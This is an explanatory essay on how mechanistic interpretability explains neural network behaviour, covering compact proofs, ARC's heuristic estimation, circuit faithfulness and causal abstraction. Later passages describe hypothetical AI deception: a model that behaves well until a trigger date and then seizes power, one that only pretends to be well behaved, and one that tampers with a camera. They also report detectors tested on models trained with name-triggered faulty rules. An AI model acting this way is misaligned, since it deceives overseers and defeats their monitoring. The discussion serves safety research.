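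Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had a single attention step, which sets how much each item in the input contributes to the output. On average, they were right for 99.92 per cent of the 64<sup>4</sup> (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

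By examining the weights, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks do this. The networks give more attention to larger numbers and then copy whatever gets the most attention. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so a 40 gets more than 200,000 times as much attention as a 30. Near ties are harder. If the input is one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets only about 53 per cent of the attention.

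Each proof shows that a network's accuracy is at least some number *b*. It combines a short general argument with a long calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never gives more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the calculation on a particular network's weights then gives *b*. Since the calculation is by far the longer part, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. They tried 102 strategies, including these three:

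| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2<sup>47</sup> | 0.9992 (exact) |
| Cubic | 2<sup>25</sup> | at least 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2<sup>21</sup> | at least 0.702 |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input, which requires no understanding of how it works.

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations, because it checks only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). For example, Gross and colleagues prove that the network gets the input 5, 12, 30, 20 right if it gets simpler inputs right, such as 5, 5, 30, 20 and 12, 12, 30, 20, whatever the order of the first three numbers.

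The sub-cubic proof relies on more of the findings about the network, such as the fact that the attention a number gets hardly depends on the last number in the input. It needs only a sixteenth as much computation as the previous proof, but its guarantee is much weaker.

Each proof entails a lower bound on the networks' accuracy, but only the brute-force proof entails their actual accuracy. The cubic proof also guarantees the right answer for each input that passes its test. About 4.7 per cent of inputs don't pass, although the networks get nearly all of these right.

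Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seem to require and provide more understanding of the network. If so, a proof's value as an explanation doesn't come only from its guarantee, because the brute-force proof has the best guarantee but provides the least understanding.

### How worst cases add up

Researchers often test an explanation of a network by ablation, which means replacing the activity of the parts the explanation leaves out, for example with their average, and checking whether the network still works. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", which replaces the unexplained parts with whatever values would do the most damage. A proof has to assume the worst because otherwise the unexplained parts could make its conclusion false.

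The worst cases for different parts of a network may not be able to occur together. Suppose one part lowers the right answer's score by 3 when the last number is 10 and has no effect when it is 20, while a second part does the reverse. The score can never fall by more than 3, but a proof that saves time by considering each part separately has to allow for a fall of 6.

The sub-cubic proofs save operations in this way. Gross and colleagues limited how much this weakened the bound by splitting some parts into an average effect, which they could combine exactly with other parts, and a small deviation from it. Without this trick, the bound falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

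The problem gets worse when errors pass through several steps. The attention from one number to another comes from multiplying four tables of weights. A single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", describes the result almost perfectly, leaving a small remainder. In *Compact Proofs*, Gibson, Gross and colleagues (2024) measure how much this remainder can vary across numbers. The exact figure is about 1.8, but finding it requires multiplying out the tables. Bounding the errors table by table and combining the worst cases gives about 97, which is more than 50 times too large. They report that this makes the guarantee trivial.

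Errors usually cancel to some extent. If 100 errors are each +1 or −1, their total could be as large as 100. But if the signs are independent and equally likely, the total is within 20 of zero about 95 per cent of the time. To use 20 as the bound in a proof, we would have to prove that the errors cancel this much. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors cancel, and suggest looking for "typical-case heuristic guarantees" instead.

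### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the work on compact proofs, is developing an alternative of this kind. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because it is hard to prove a lack of structure. A heuristic explanation instead gives a best guess by assuming there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and the guess may change if someone points out more. For example, we can estimate that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are 0 by treating the digits as random.

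*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the main assumption behind such estimates. If we have probabilities for A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we presume they are independent and estimate the probability that both are true as P(A) × P(B).

Their first example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we presume that "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" are independent, the probability of both is about 1/(ln N)<sup>2</sup>, so we expect about N/(ln N)<sup>2</sup> pairs up to N. This number grows without limit as N grows. By presuming that different pairs are independent too, Christiano and colleagues estimate a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes.

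Such an estimate can be wrong by chance. We would expect slightly more than one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. This is no reason to give up the method, since randomly chosen numbers would sometimes include that many pairs too.

A heuristic argument can also be wrong because we missed a connection. The same reasoning implies, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many primes *x* for which *x* + 1 is also prime. But one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for the possibility that whether *x* is prime is related to whether *x* + 1 is prime.

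For twin primes, the known connections change the estimate much less. If *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by other primes partly offsets this, so the estimate rises by about 30 per cent overall.

Christiano and colleagues stress that every step in these arguments is deductively valid except the presumption of independence, which is heuristic. A deductivist could therefore add independence as a premise and get an explanation that entails the estimate. But this premise is as hard to establish as "this was one of the most normal mornings on which it rained".

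### What a heuristic estimator should do

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and accepts the proof only if it is valid. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program for heuristic arguments, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity X and a set of arguments, and always return a best guess, even with no arguments at all. They list six properties it should have:

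- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of *a*X + *b*Y is *a* times its estimate of X plus *b* times its estimate of Y.
- If there is a proof that X is at least 0, some argument makes its estimate at least 0, whatever other arguments it has.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change its estimate.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, its estimate of XY is its estimate of X times its estimate of Y.

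In 2022, they knew of no estimator that had all six. Some obvious candidates fail badly, such as one that always returns the midpoint of the range in which someone has proved X to lie. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four add up to 1. But the estimator would give each a value of 1/2, for a total of 2.

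Christiano and colleagues left off the list the attractive property that a further valid argument never makes an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we know nothing else about them. Our estimate of their sum is 0. If someone proves that A is +1, our estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has increased our error from 1 to 2. In a longer sum, someone could mislead us by proving only which terms are +1.

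Proved bounds don't have this weakness, because a new proof can only narrow the range of possible values. A similar difficulty arises in Hempel's example of John Jones, where a true premise about a resistant strain of his infection reversed the support for his recovery. Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity deals with that case by including everything we know, but the misleading proof about A can be part of everything we know and still take us further from the truth.

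### Surprise accounting

A heuristic explanation need not entail what it explains, so ARC proposed another way to measure how good it is, called surprise accounting. An outcome with probability *p* has a surprise of log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. Surprise accounting rates an explanation as better when the total surprise is lower, where the total is the surprise of the explanation itself plus the surprise of the outcome given the explanation. The surprise of the explanation depends on how many things had to "work out" for no apparent reason.

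ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. It has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, so there are 256 possible combinations. Its top and bottom halves each use all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for every combination.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
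|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs have a surprise of 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.

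Next, we compare the NOT gates in the two halves. In the first layer, one half has a NOT gate exactly where the other doesn't, but in the later layers the NOT gates are in the same places. Recording this for 15 pairs of positions takes 15 more bits. Given this pattern, the two inputs to the last gate are slightly more likely to differ, which raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to about 0.78.

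Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. This takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half must now always give the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE, which makes the output always TRUE.

This last explanation entails the outcome. Checking all 256 combinations would also entail it, but ARC counts that as no better than having no explanation.

The other two explanations do poorly by Hempel's standard. If we know only that the last gate is an OR, the probability of 256 TRUEs is 0.75<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>−32</sup>, so Hempel would say we can't explain the pattern. But on ARC's measure, noticing the OR gate removes more than half of the surprise. This measure is closer to the standard of Gärdenfors, who asked only that an explanation raise the probability of what it explains.

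The measure can also undervalue a step toward a complete explanation. The pattern of NOT gates reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the pattern of AND and OR gates would not guarantee the output without it.

### A heuristic estimate beside the proofs

*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu 2024) applies this approach to a transformer that picks the largest number. Wu follows the likely range of values through each step of the network's calculation, without running the network on any inputs. He tracks ten averages for each quantity and treats quantities as independent where he can't easily work out how they are related. The estimate takes about three seconds on his computer.

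For a well-trained network, Wu estimated an accuracy of 0.99992 and measured 0.99990 by sampling. ARC compares this favourably with the proofs, whose bounds are much further from the true accuracy. However, his network picks the largest of ten numbers, not four, and the ten are always distinct. He also measures accuracy by the average probability that the network gives to the right answer. So his 0.99992 and the cubic proof's 0.953 concern different quantities.

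The match for the well-trained network is not a demanding test either, since a guess of 1 would have been off by only 0.0001. Wu also tried his method on 100 copies of the network with random noise added to their weights, and his estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. This is still fairly accurate, but it matters for safety that the method tends to overestimate. The cubic proof's bound is about 4.6 points too low on average, but it can never be too high.

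### Estimating without sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on a random sample of inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets this as the standard to beat. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, for every kind of network, there is an estimator that can do at least as well as sampling in about the same time. For each network, the estimator may use an explanation not much longer than the list of the network's weights. If sampling uses 1/ε<sup>2</sup> inputs, the estimator's squared error must be at most about ε<sup>2</sup> times the variance of the outputs.

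The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC doesn't define this word exactly, but the main idea is that the estimator must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes *n*-bit inputs, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. We then try 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator returns 100/2<sup>*n*</sup>, because it counts the 100 outputs and still assumes an average of 0 for the rest. If the output really is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the estimator needs that explanation before it can return 1.

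An explanation could trivially succeed by containing the answer, so ARC requires the same explanation to help answer a randomly chosen question about the network.

ARC's main purpose is to estimate the probability of rare disasters. Suppose a disaster requires three failures, each with a probability of one in a million. If the failures are independent, the disaster's probability is 10<sup>−18</sup>, and we would need about 10<sup>18</sup> samples to estimate it directly. We can instead estimate the three separate probabilities with about three million samples and multiply them. But if one hidden fault causes all three failures, the disaster's probability is one in a million, and the estimate is 10<sup>12</sup> times too low.

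In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presented an algorithm that can outperform sampling for one class of networks. These are multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer feeds only into the next. Their weights are random, as they are before training. The algorithm describes the activity in each layer by summary statistics, such as averages and correlations, and uses them to calculate the statistics for the next layer.

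For a network with *n* units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> to reach an error of about ε. If ε is small enough compared with 1/*n*, ARC's algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε<sup>2</sup>, which is *n* times faster. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations, though they often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the code.

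The advantage was greater for rare events. Drawing N samples is almost useless for estimating probabilities much smaller than 1/N. With a similar number of operations, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent.

These results apply only to untrained networks. In a trained network, complicated relationships between many units can matter much more, and the algorithm ignores most of them. ARC hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about which ones to track. By the end of 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second layer was trained. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks that do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, but ARC still describes them as uninterpreted.

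### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of its plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he argues that it is unclear which facts about a network need an explanation. For example, the language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the words usually occurred together in its training text. Nothing inside the network explains this further, so we have to accept it as a brute fact. But if we also accept as a brute fact that a model behaves well whenever we ask it to, our explanation is useless for safety, because it would also fit a model that only pretended to be well behaved. Matolcsi sees no clear way to decide which facts we can accept without explanation.

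He also worries about how much computation the search for an explanation would take. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having a theory connecting the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would seem better, but a program searching for it might have to rediscover Newton's theory. This could take far more computation than training the model did, and the program might run out of computing power before it found anything relevant to deception.

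A third problem concerns explanations that cite goals. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a camera shows that the diamond is still there. We can explain the picture by saying that the system wants the camera to show a diamond and is very competent. But this would explain the picture equally well if the system had let someone steal the diamond and tampered with the camera.

ARC's researchers accepted part of this. One of them agreed in reply to Matolcsi that any realistic use of the method has to deal with facts learned from data. Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026, went further in a later reply, saying that ARC now aims to explain everything about a network that is a matter of computation, and to accept brute facts only about the data. For example, ARC should be able to estimate from a chess program's weights how much less likely it is to win against a given opponent after losing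 its queen, and to do so more accurately than by playing out a set of games.

Christiano prefers the simplest facts about the data that are enough to derive the model's behaviour. An example of a simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it should not count as a brute fact if simpler facts will do.

He also thinks that ARC no longer has to choose which behaviours to explain. It wants a single explanation, about as large as the network, that helps answer typical questions about it. The explanation could leave out unimportant details, because the estimator would work them out by spending more time on them.

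The distinction between data and computation is a better answer than ARC had in 2025, because it shows, at least in principle, why good behaviour needs an explanation and "Obama" doesn't. But Christiano acknowledges that explaining all of a model's computation is a more ambitious goal than the one Matolcsi criticised, and ARC has not yet done it for trained networks.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the researcher Mike Winer describes ARC's current plan, which is to watch a network during training, record new structure as it appears, and turn this into advice for an estimator. The estimator would then give the probability that the network does something catastrophic, and further training would reduce that probability. The plan involves watching the training because the structure may be impossible to find in the finished weights if something has scrambled them.

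Winer says that ARC hasn't found a single non-trivial case in which it fully understands how to turn structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag". The best results are still for random networks, and ARC has launched a public contest to improve on those results.

### Typicality or default?

The assumption that there is no further structure can be a claim about what is typical, or a default that we hold until we have a reason to drop it. ARC's arguments often need both. For almost all real numbers, by the usual measure of length, a tenth of the decimal digits are 0. This is a theorem about what is typical, and it doesn't entail anything about π. To apply it to π, we have to assume by default that π is not an exception. The default fails for 1/7, because its decimal digits repeat 142857 and so never include a 0.

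ARC's result about random networks is also a typicality claim. The algorithm's error is small on average over random draws of the weights, so it is small for most draws. We can apply this to one untrained network by assuming that its weights are typical. We know this assumption is false for a trained network, because training selects weights that do something unusual. Wilhelm's scientist Amber is in a similar position after her colleague tells her that he has specially prepared the gas.

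Winer suggests that weights unusual by one measure may be typical by another. If we could describe the structure that training adds, we could treat the trained weights as a random draw from all the weights with that structure. This brings back the problem of contrived measures, since any weights are typical by a measure that counts only them. Surprise accounting is a partial answer, because it adds each detail of the explanation to the total surprise, so a measure that we could describe only by listing every weight would not reduce the total. This test is more exact than Goldstein's demand that a measure be natural, but ARC has yet to make it work for a realistic network.

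The default in ARC's arguments also differs from Boutilier and Becher's. For the sprinkler's 1,000 independent mornings, a heuristic estimator multiplies the probabilities and gets about a 0.37 probability of wet grass on all of them, while default conditionals make wet grass normal on all of them. In ARC's arguments, only the presumption of independence works like a default, and it can fail in one respect without failing in others. Once we notice that *x* and *x* + 2 are both odd or both even, we correct the estimate for that and still treat them as otherwise unrelated. Under rational closure, by contrast, once we learned that Tweety is a penguin, we also could no longer conclude that it has feathers.

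A default of this kind depends on what people have noticed. *Research update*, a post about heuristic estimators, describes an estimate as the "best guess" of an observer who has done only the computations in the arguments given. Railton's complaint against Hempel therefore applies here too. Someone who hasn't noticed that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even has a good heuristic explanation of why there are infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes, although the only such pair is 2 and 3.

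To avoid this, we could say that a heuristic explanation is correct only if no further structure would change its estimate, whether or not anyone has noticed that structure. The lack of further structure is then a premise that can be true or false, and mathematicians can sometimes prove something close to it. Winer's example is estimating how many numbers below 2<sup>30</sup> have an even number of prime factors. If we treat each number as an independent coin toss, we estimate about half. Mathematicians have proved that the proportion approaches half as the range grows. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the primes are distributed, implies that the even and odd counts stay nearly as close as the counts of heads and tails would. For π and most trained networks, the lack of further structure remains an assumption.

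## What circuit explanations claim about a model's output

ARC's estimators must account for a network's whole calculation. Most interpretability researchers instead look for a circuit, the few parts of a network that matter for one behaviour. In a transformer, these parts are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons, which process it at each word. A circuit can also specify which connections between the parts matter.

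### How researchers find and test a circuit

The best-known circuit concerns prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the small language model GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of the model responsible by altering their activity and seeing how the answer changed. Automated methods do much the same. ACDC, for example, works backwards from the output through the network's connections and drops those that make little difference.

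To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If the full network scores "Mary" 4 points above "John" and the ablated network scores it 3 points above, the circuit recovers 75 per cent of the difference. Researchers call this percentage the circuit's faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 87 per cent.

There is no fixed threshold for how faithful a circuit must be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports tests of circuits for the same task in a network with 32,491 connections. Faithfulness levelled off at 85 to 90 per cent, and closing the remaining gap took a much larger circuit. Sufficient feature sets also have to grow a lot to remove the last few exceptions.

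### The replacement activity sets the background

Ablation replaces the activity of part of a model with something else, most simply zero. Researchers also use the part's average activity over many prompts, or its activity on one other prompt, which is called resampling. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that this choice can change which circuit is correct.

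One example is a tiny transformer that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". We know exactly how it works because people wrote its program and compiled it into weights. One of its connections carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the connection. The circuit can leave it out if we instead resample, replacing the connection's value with its value on another input, because the two values are identical.

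For the prompt about flowers, Wang and colleagues took averages over prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The averages keep what these prompts have in common, including that a name should come next. The resulting circuit helps explain why GPT-2 answered "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it answered with a name at all. To include the parts that determine that a name should come next, Miller and colleagues recommend using zeros instead of averages. The choice of replacement therefore determines what the question takes for granted, as van Fraassen's list of alternatives does.

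This makes the choice of replacement legitimate, as long as researchers state it. But some other choices in a test are harder to connect to any question. Miller and colleagues found that the same circuit could score below 0 or above 100 per cent, depending on details such as whether they ablated whole parts or single connections.

### What an average score supports

Faithfulness scores are usually averages over a set of prompts. If a circuit recovers 190 per cent of the difference on one prompt and −10 per cent on another, its average is 90 per cent, which looks good even though the circuit does badly on both. Miller and colleagues found a similarly wide spread for the GPT-2 circuit, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

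An average error supports a claim about most prompts only if errors can't cancel. If we measure each error as a distance, which is never negative, at most 1/*k* of the prompts can have an error of *k* times the average or more. For example, if the average error is 0.01, the error is 1 or more on at most 1 per cent of prompts. This is a claim about what is typical, and it doesn't identify the exceptions.

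uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the exceptions. They compared the full network's probabilities for the next word with the circuit's, using a measure called KL divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Over a million combinations of a prompt with a replacement prompt, the divergence averaged 5.15 for the GPT-2 circuit and reached 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that parts outside the circuit lie dormant in most contexts and become active when the prompt is romantic.

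Their test was harsher than the original one because they also took replacement activity from prompts about different objects and places. Some failures may come from the replacement rather than the circuit. In a similar test of a circuit that completes descriptions of computer code, seven of the ten worst cases shared one replacement prompt. A third circuit, which completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year, did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the full network's.

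uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculate how many prompts one needs to say something about nearly all of them. With 1,049 random prompts, they can state a limit that, with 95 per cent confidence, the error stays within on at least 99 per cent of the task's prompts. No random sample can establish such a limit for every prompt.

### Exact and approximate causal abstraction

A list of parts doesn't tell us what the parts compute. For that, researchers propose a simple algorithm, such as "find the name that occurs twice and answer with the other one", and match its steps to parts of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines what it takes for the match to be exact. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention *i* that ω covers, we need

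τ(result of *i* in the network) = result of ω(*i*) in the algorithm.

In the example, one intervention might replace the network's activity for "the repeated name is John" with the activity for "the repeated name is Mary". The algorithm would then output "John", so the network has to output "John" too.

An exact abstraction entails the network's output, but only the details that the translation preserves. If we run the algorithm on an input that the translation covers, the network's answer must correspond to the algorithm's. If τ translates every state in which "Mary" is the most likely word simply as "Mary", for example, the abstraction doesn't entail the probability that the network gave that word.

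Abstractions of real networks are usually approximate. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) distinguishes two ways of measuring the mismatch. The first is the largest difference between the network and the algorithm under any intervention. If that difference is at most α, the algorithm entails the network's output to within α. The second is the expected difference over a distribution of interventions, which can be small even if the errors are large in rare cases. A high average faithfulness score is at best evidence that the expected difference is small.

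Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits of the first kind for circuits in image networks. They join the circuit and the full network into one combined network, then use a verifier to check that the two sets of scores differ by at most δ for every image in a region. So if the circuit scores "7" more than 2δ above every other digit, the full network must also choose "7", since its score for "7" can be at most δ lower and any other score at most δ higher. Hadad and colleagues can also prove that the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's when the activity of the other parts is replaced with any activity that images in the region can produce. This removes the need to choose one replacement, and is a milder version of the pessimal ablation in compact proofs.

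More than one circuit may match a network's output exactly on every input. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with two inputs, *p* and *q*, and six parts. The parts compute *q*, *p*, *p*, *p* XOR *q*, *p* XOR *q*, and 0, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. Combining all six with XOR gives *q*, because the other terms cancel. The first part alone also gives *q*, and so do the second and fourth together, since *p* XOR (*p* XOR *q*) = *q*. These two circuits share no parts, yet each gives the right output for every input.

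In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of copying a sequence, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only with words of one frequency also helped with words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. They conclude that searching for a circuit picks out one of many interchangeable ones.

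That is a problem only if there has to be one correct circuit. Williams and colleagues question this assumption, pointing out that biologists study the same organism at the level of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know. But even if several descriptions can be correct, we need a way to tell whether two of them compete. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) note that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent.

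### An attribution graph for a single prompt

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used diagrams called attribution graphs to trace the causes of individual answers from the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A more direct path also leads from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

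To draw such a graph, the researchers replace the model's multilayer perceptrons with a substitute made of features that people can interpret more easily. The substitute is imperfect, so the graph includes error terms that make up the difference between the substitute's activity and the model's. The researchers also fix the attention patterns at their values on this prompt, so the graph shows what information passed from "Dallas" to later words, but not why the model attended to "Dallas".

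With the error terms and attention patterns included, the substitute reproduces the model's answer exactly. The unpruned graph therefore entails "Austin", but only because the background assumptions T include numbers copied from the model's own run. This is close to making an entailment trivial by adding whatever premise it needs. The interpretable features alone don't guarantee the answer, and the researchers also prune the graph to make it readable. They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small part of what the model does.

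### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account

Whether such gaps matter depends on what a mechanistic explanation has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions:

- It is about the network itself, not the wider software that uses the network.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It traces a continuous chain of causes from start to finish.
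- It makes predictions that could turn out false.

They also require an explanation to match more than the network's outputs. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps closely match the network's activity at each layer. An algorithm that always gave the network's answers through different intermediate steps would fail this test.

None of the conditions mentions entailment, but the third comes close, since an exact account of every step would entail the output. By that standard, the error terms in the Dallas graph are gaps in the account. However, "closely match" allows approximation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the precision an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Guaranteeing a model's safety requires more precision than steering it.

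In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give criteria for what makes one explanation better than another, including accuracy, simplicity, success with new data, appeal to general laws, and the ability to account for many observations together. They define accuracy as the probability of the data given the explanation, so an explanation that entails the data has the highest possible accuracy, but one that doesn't entail it can still be good.

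They also want explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve the score log(accuracy) minus complexity. With its sign reversed, this score is nearly ARC's total surprise. A change that adds 3 bits of complexity improves the score only if it removes more than 3 bits of surprise.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge circuits to be accurate and testable but poor at unifying different behaviours, since researchers usually study each circuit separately. They find compact proofs more promising, though nobody yet knows how to get informative proofs for much larger networks.

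### Neurons as reasons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) treat each neuron as a reason for or against conclusions such as "This image shows a 3". They record the neuron's activity on a sample of images, multiply each image's probability by *e* raised to the neuron's activity on that image, and rescale the probabilities so that they total 1. The neuron's strength as a reason for a conclusion is half the logarithm of the factor by which this update changes the conclusion's odds.

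Suppose the sample has four equally likely images, two of which show a 3. If a neuron's activity is 2 on those two images and 0 on the others, the odds of "This image shows a 3" rise from 1 to *e*<sup>2</sup>, and the probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. The neuron's strength is ½ × 2 = 1. A negative strength would mean the neuron counts against the conclusion.

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits. They picked the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against an image's digit and pushed their activity far in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network then always gave a different label. Making it choose a particular new digit worked only about 60 per cent of the time for most digits. These tests show that the chosen neurons can change the label, but the changes in activity were so large that the tests are weaker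 evidence of what the neurons contributed to the original label.

Reasons of this kind don't entail an output, since other neurons can outweigh them. They only raise its probability, which is all Gärdenfors required of an explanation. A neuron's strength describes its activity over the whole sample, so a neuron that counts strongly for "3" may have been inactive on the image we want to explain.

### Checking whether an output has its usual causes

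Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to tell whether a model's new output arises in the same way as its usual outputs. For some purposes this is enough, even if we don't know why the model gives its usual outputs. Mark Xu of ARC explains the idea in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. During training, people can check that a model behaves well. If they could also tell that a later output came from the same mechanism as that good behavior, they would have some reason to trust it even when they couldn't check its consequences.

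Filan proposes a difficult case in which a model checks the date every day and plans to behave well until day 50, then seize power. If training covers only the first 40 days, the model behaves perfectly throughout training. Xu answers that any explanation of this good behaviour must include the premise that the check always found a date before day 50. On day 50 that premise is false, so a detector should raise an alarm even if nobody knows what the model will do next. In Pollock's terms, the alarm is an undercutting defeater for the belief that the model will keep behaving well.

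Many harmless things change after training, such as the year. Xu hopes that a model which adds larger numbers than before, but by the same method, would not set off the alarm. Filan replies that someone learning a new board game reasons in the same way as before only if the reasoning is described very generally. Under such a general description, Filan argues, a model that was always waiting for its chance also does nothing new when it acts. Xu calls this objection extremely valid. Anyone applying the method has to decide how finely to distinguish mechanisms, much as anyone explaining a gas by typicality has to decide which facts about it to include.

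*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested simple detectors. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose trained two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set, such as "Alice", and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as "Bob". The detectors learned what was normal from easy "Alice" questions, then had to pick out "Bob" cases among harder questions with new names. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random "Bob" case as more unusual than a random "Alice" case, so guessing gives 0.5.

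No detector worked for every model and task. The best detectors scored 1.0 on addition for both models. But on questions about city populations, the average score for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.49, even though that model had learned to treat the two groups of names differently.

Some of the questions had the same answer under both rules, so the output alone could not show which rule the model had used. On these questions, one detector scored 0.93 for the other model, Mistral 7B. This suggests that a model's internal activity can differ depending on how it reached an answer, even when the answer is the same. But the detector may have responded to the kind of name in the prompt rather than to the faulty rule.

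### Whether a circuit for many prompts explains one answer

Suppose GPT-2 completes a new prompt about John and Mary with "Mary". Does the circuit that researchers found using many similar prompts explain this answer?

There is a good case that it does, because the circuit's parts belong to the network that produced this answer, and the network ran them on this prompt. In this respect, the circuit resembles the pianist's training. It is more than a statistic about past answers, which would be comparable to the fact that bobcats typically have short tails.

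However, the network also ran everything outside the circuit, and what matters for most prompts may not matter for a given one. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that differently worded prompts for the same task activate distinct circuits. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), the measured importance of a connection can vary so much between prompts that the average depends heavily on which prompts are sampled. *Certified Circuits* (2026) raises the question of whether a circuit captures a concept or only accidental features of the data. These findings make it risky to infer the cause of one answer from an average.

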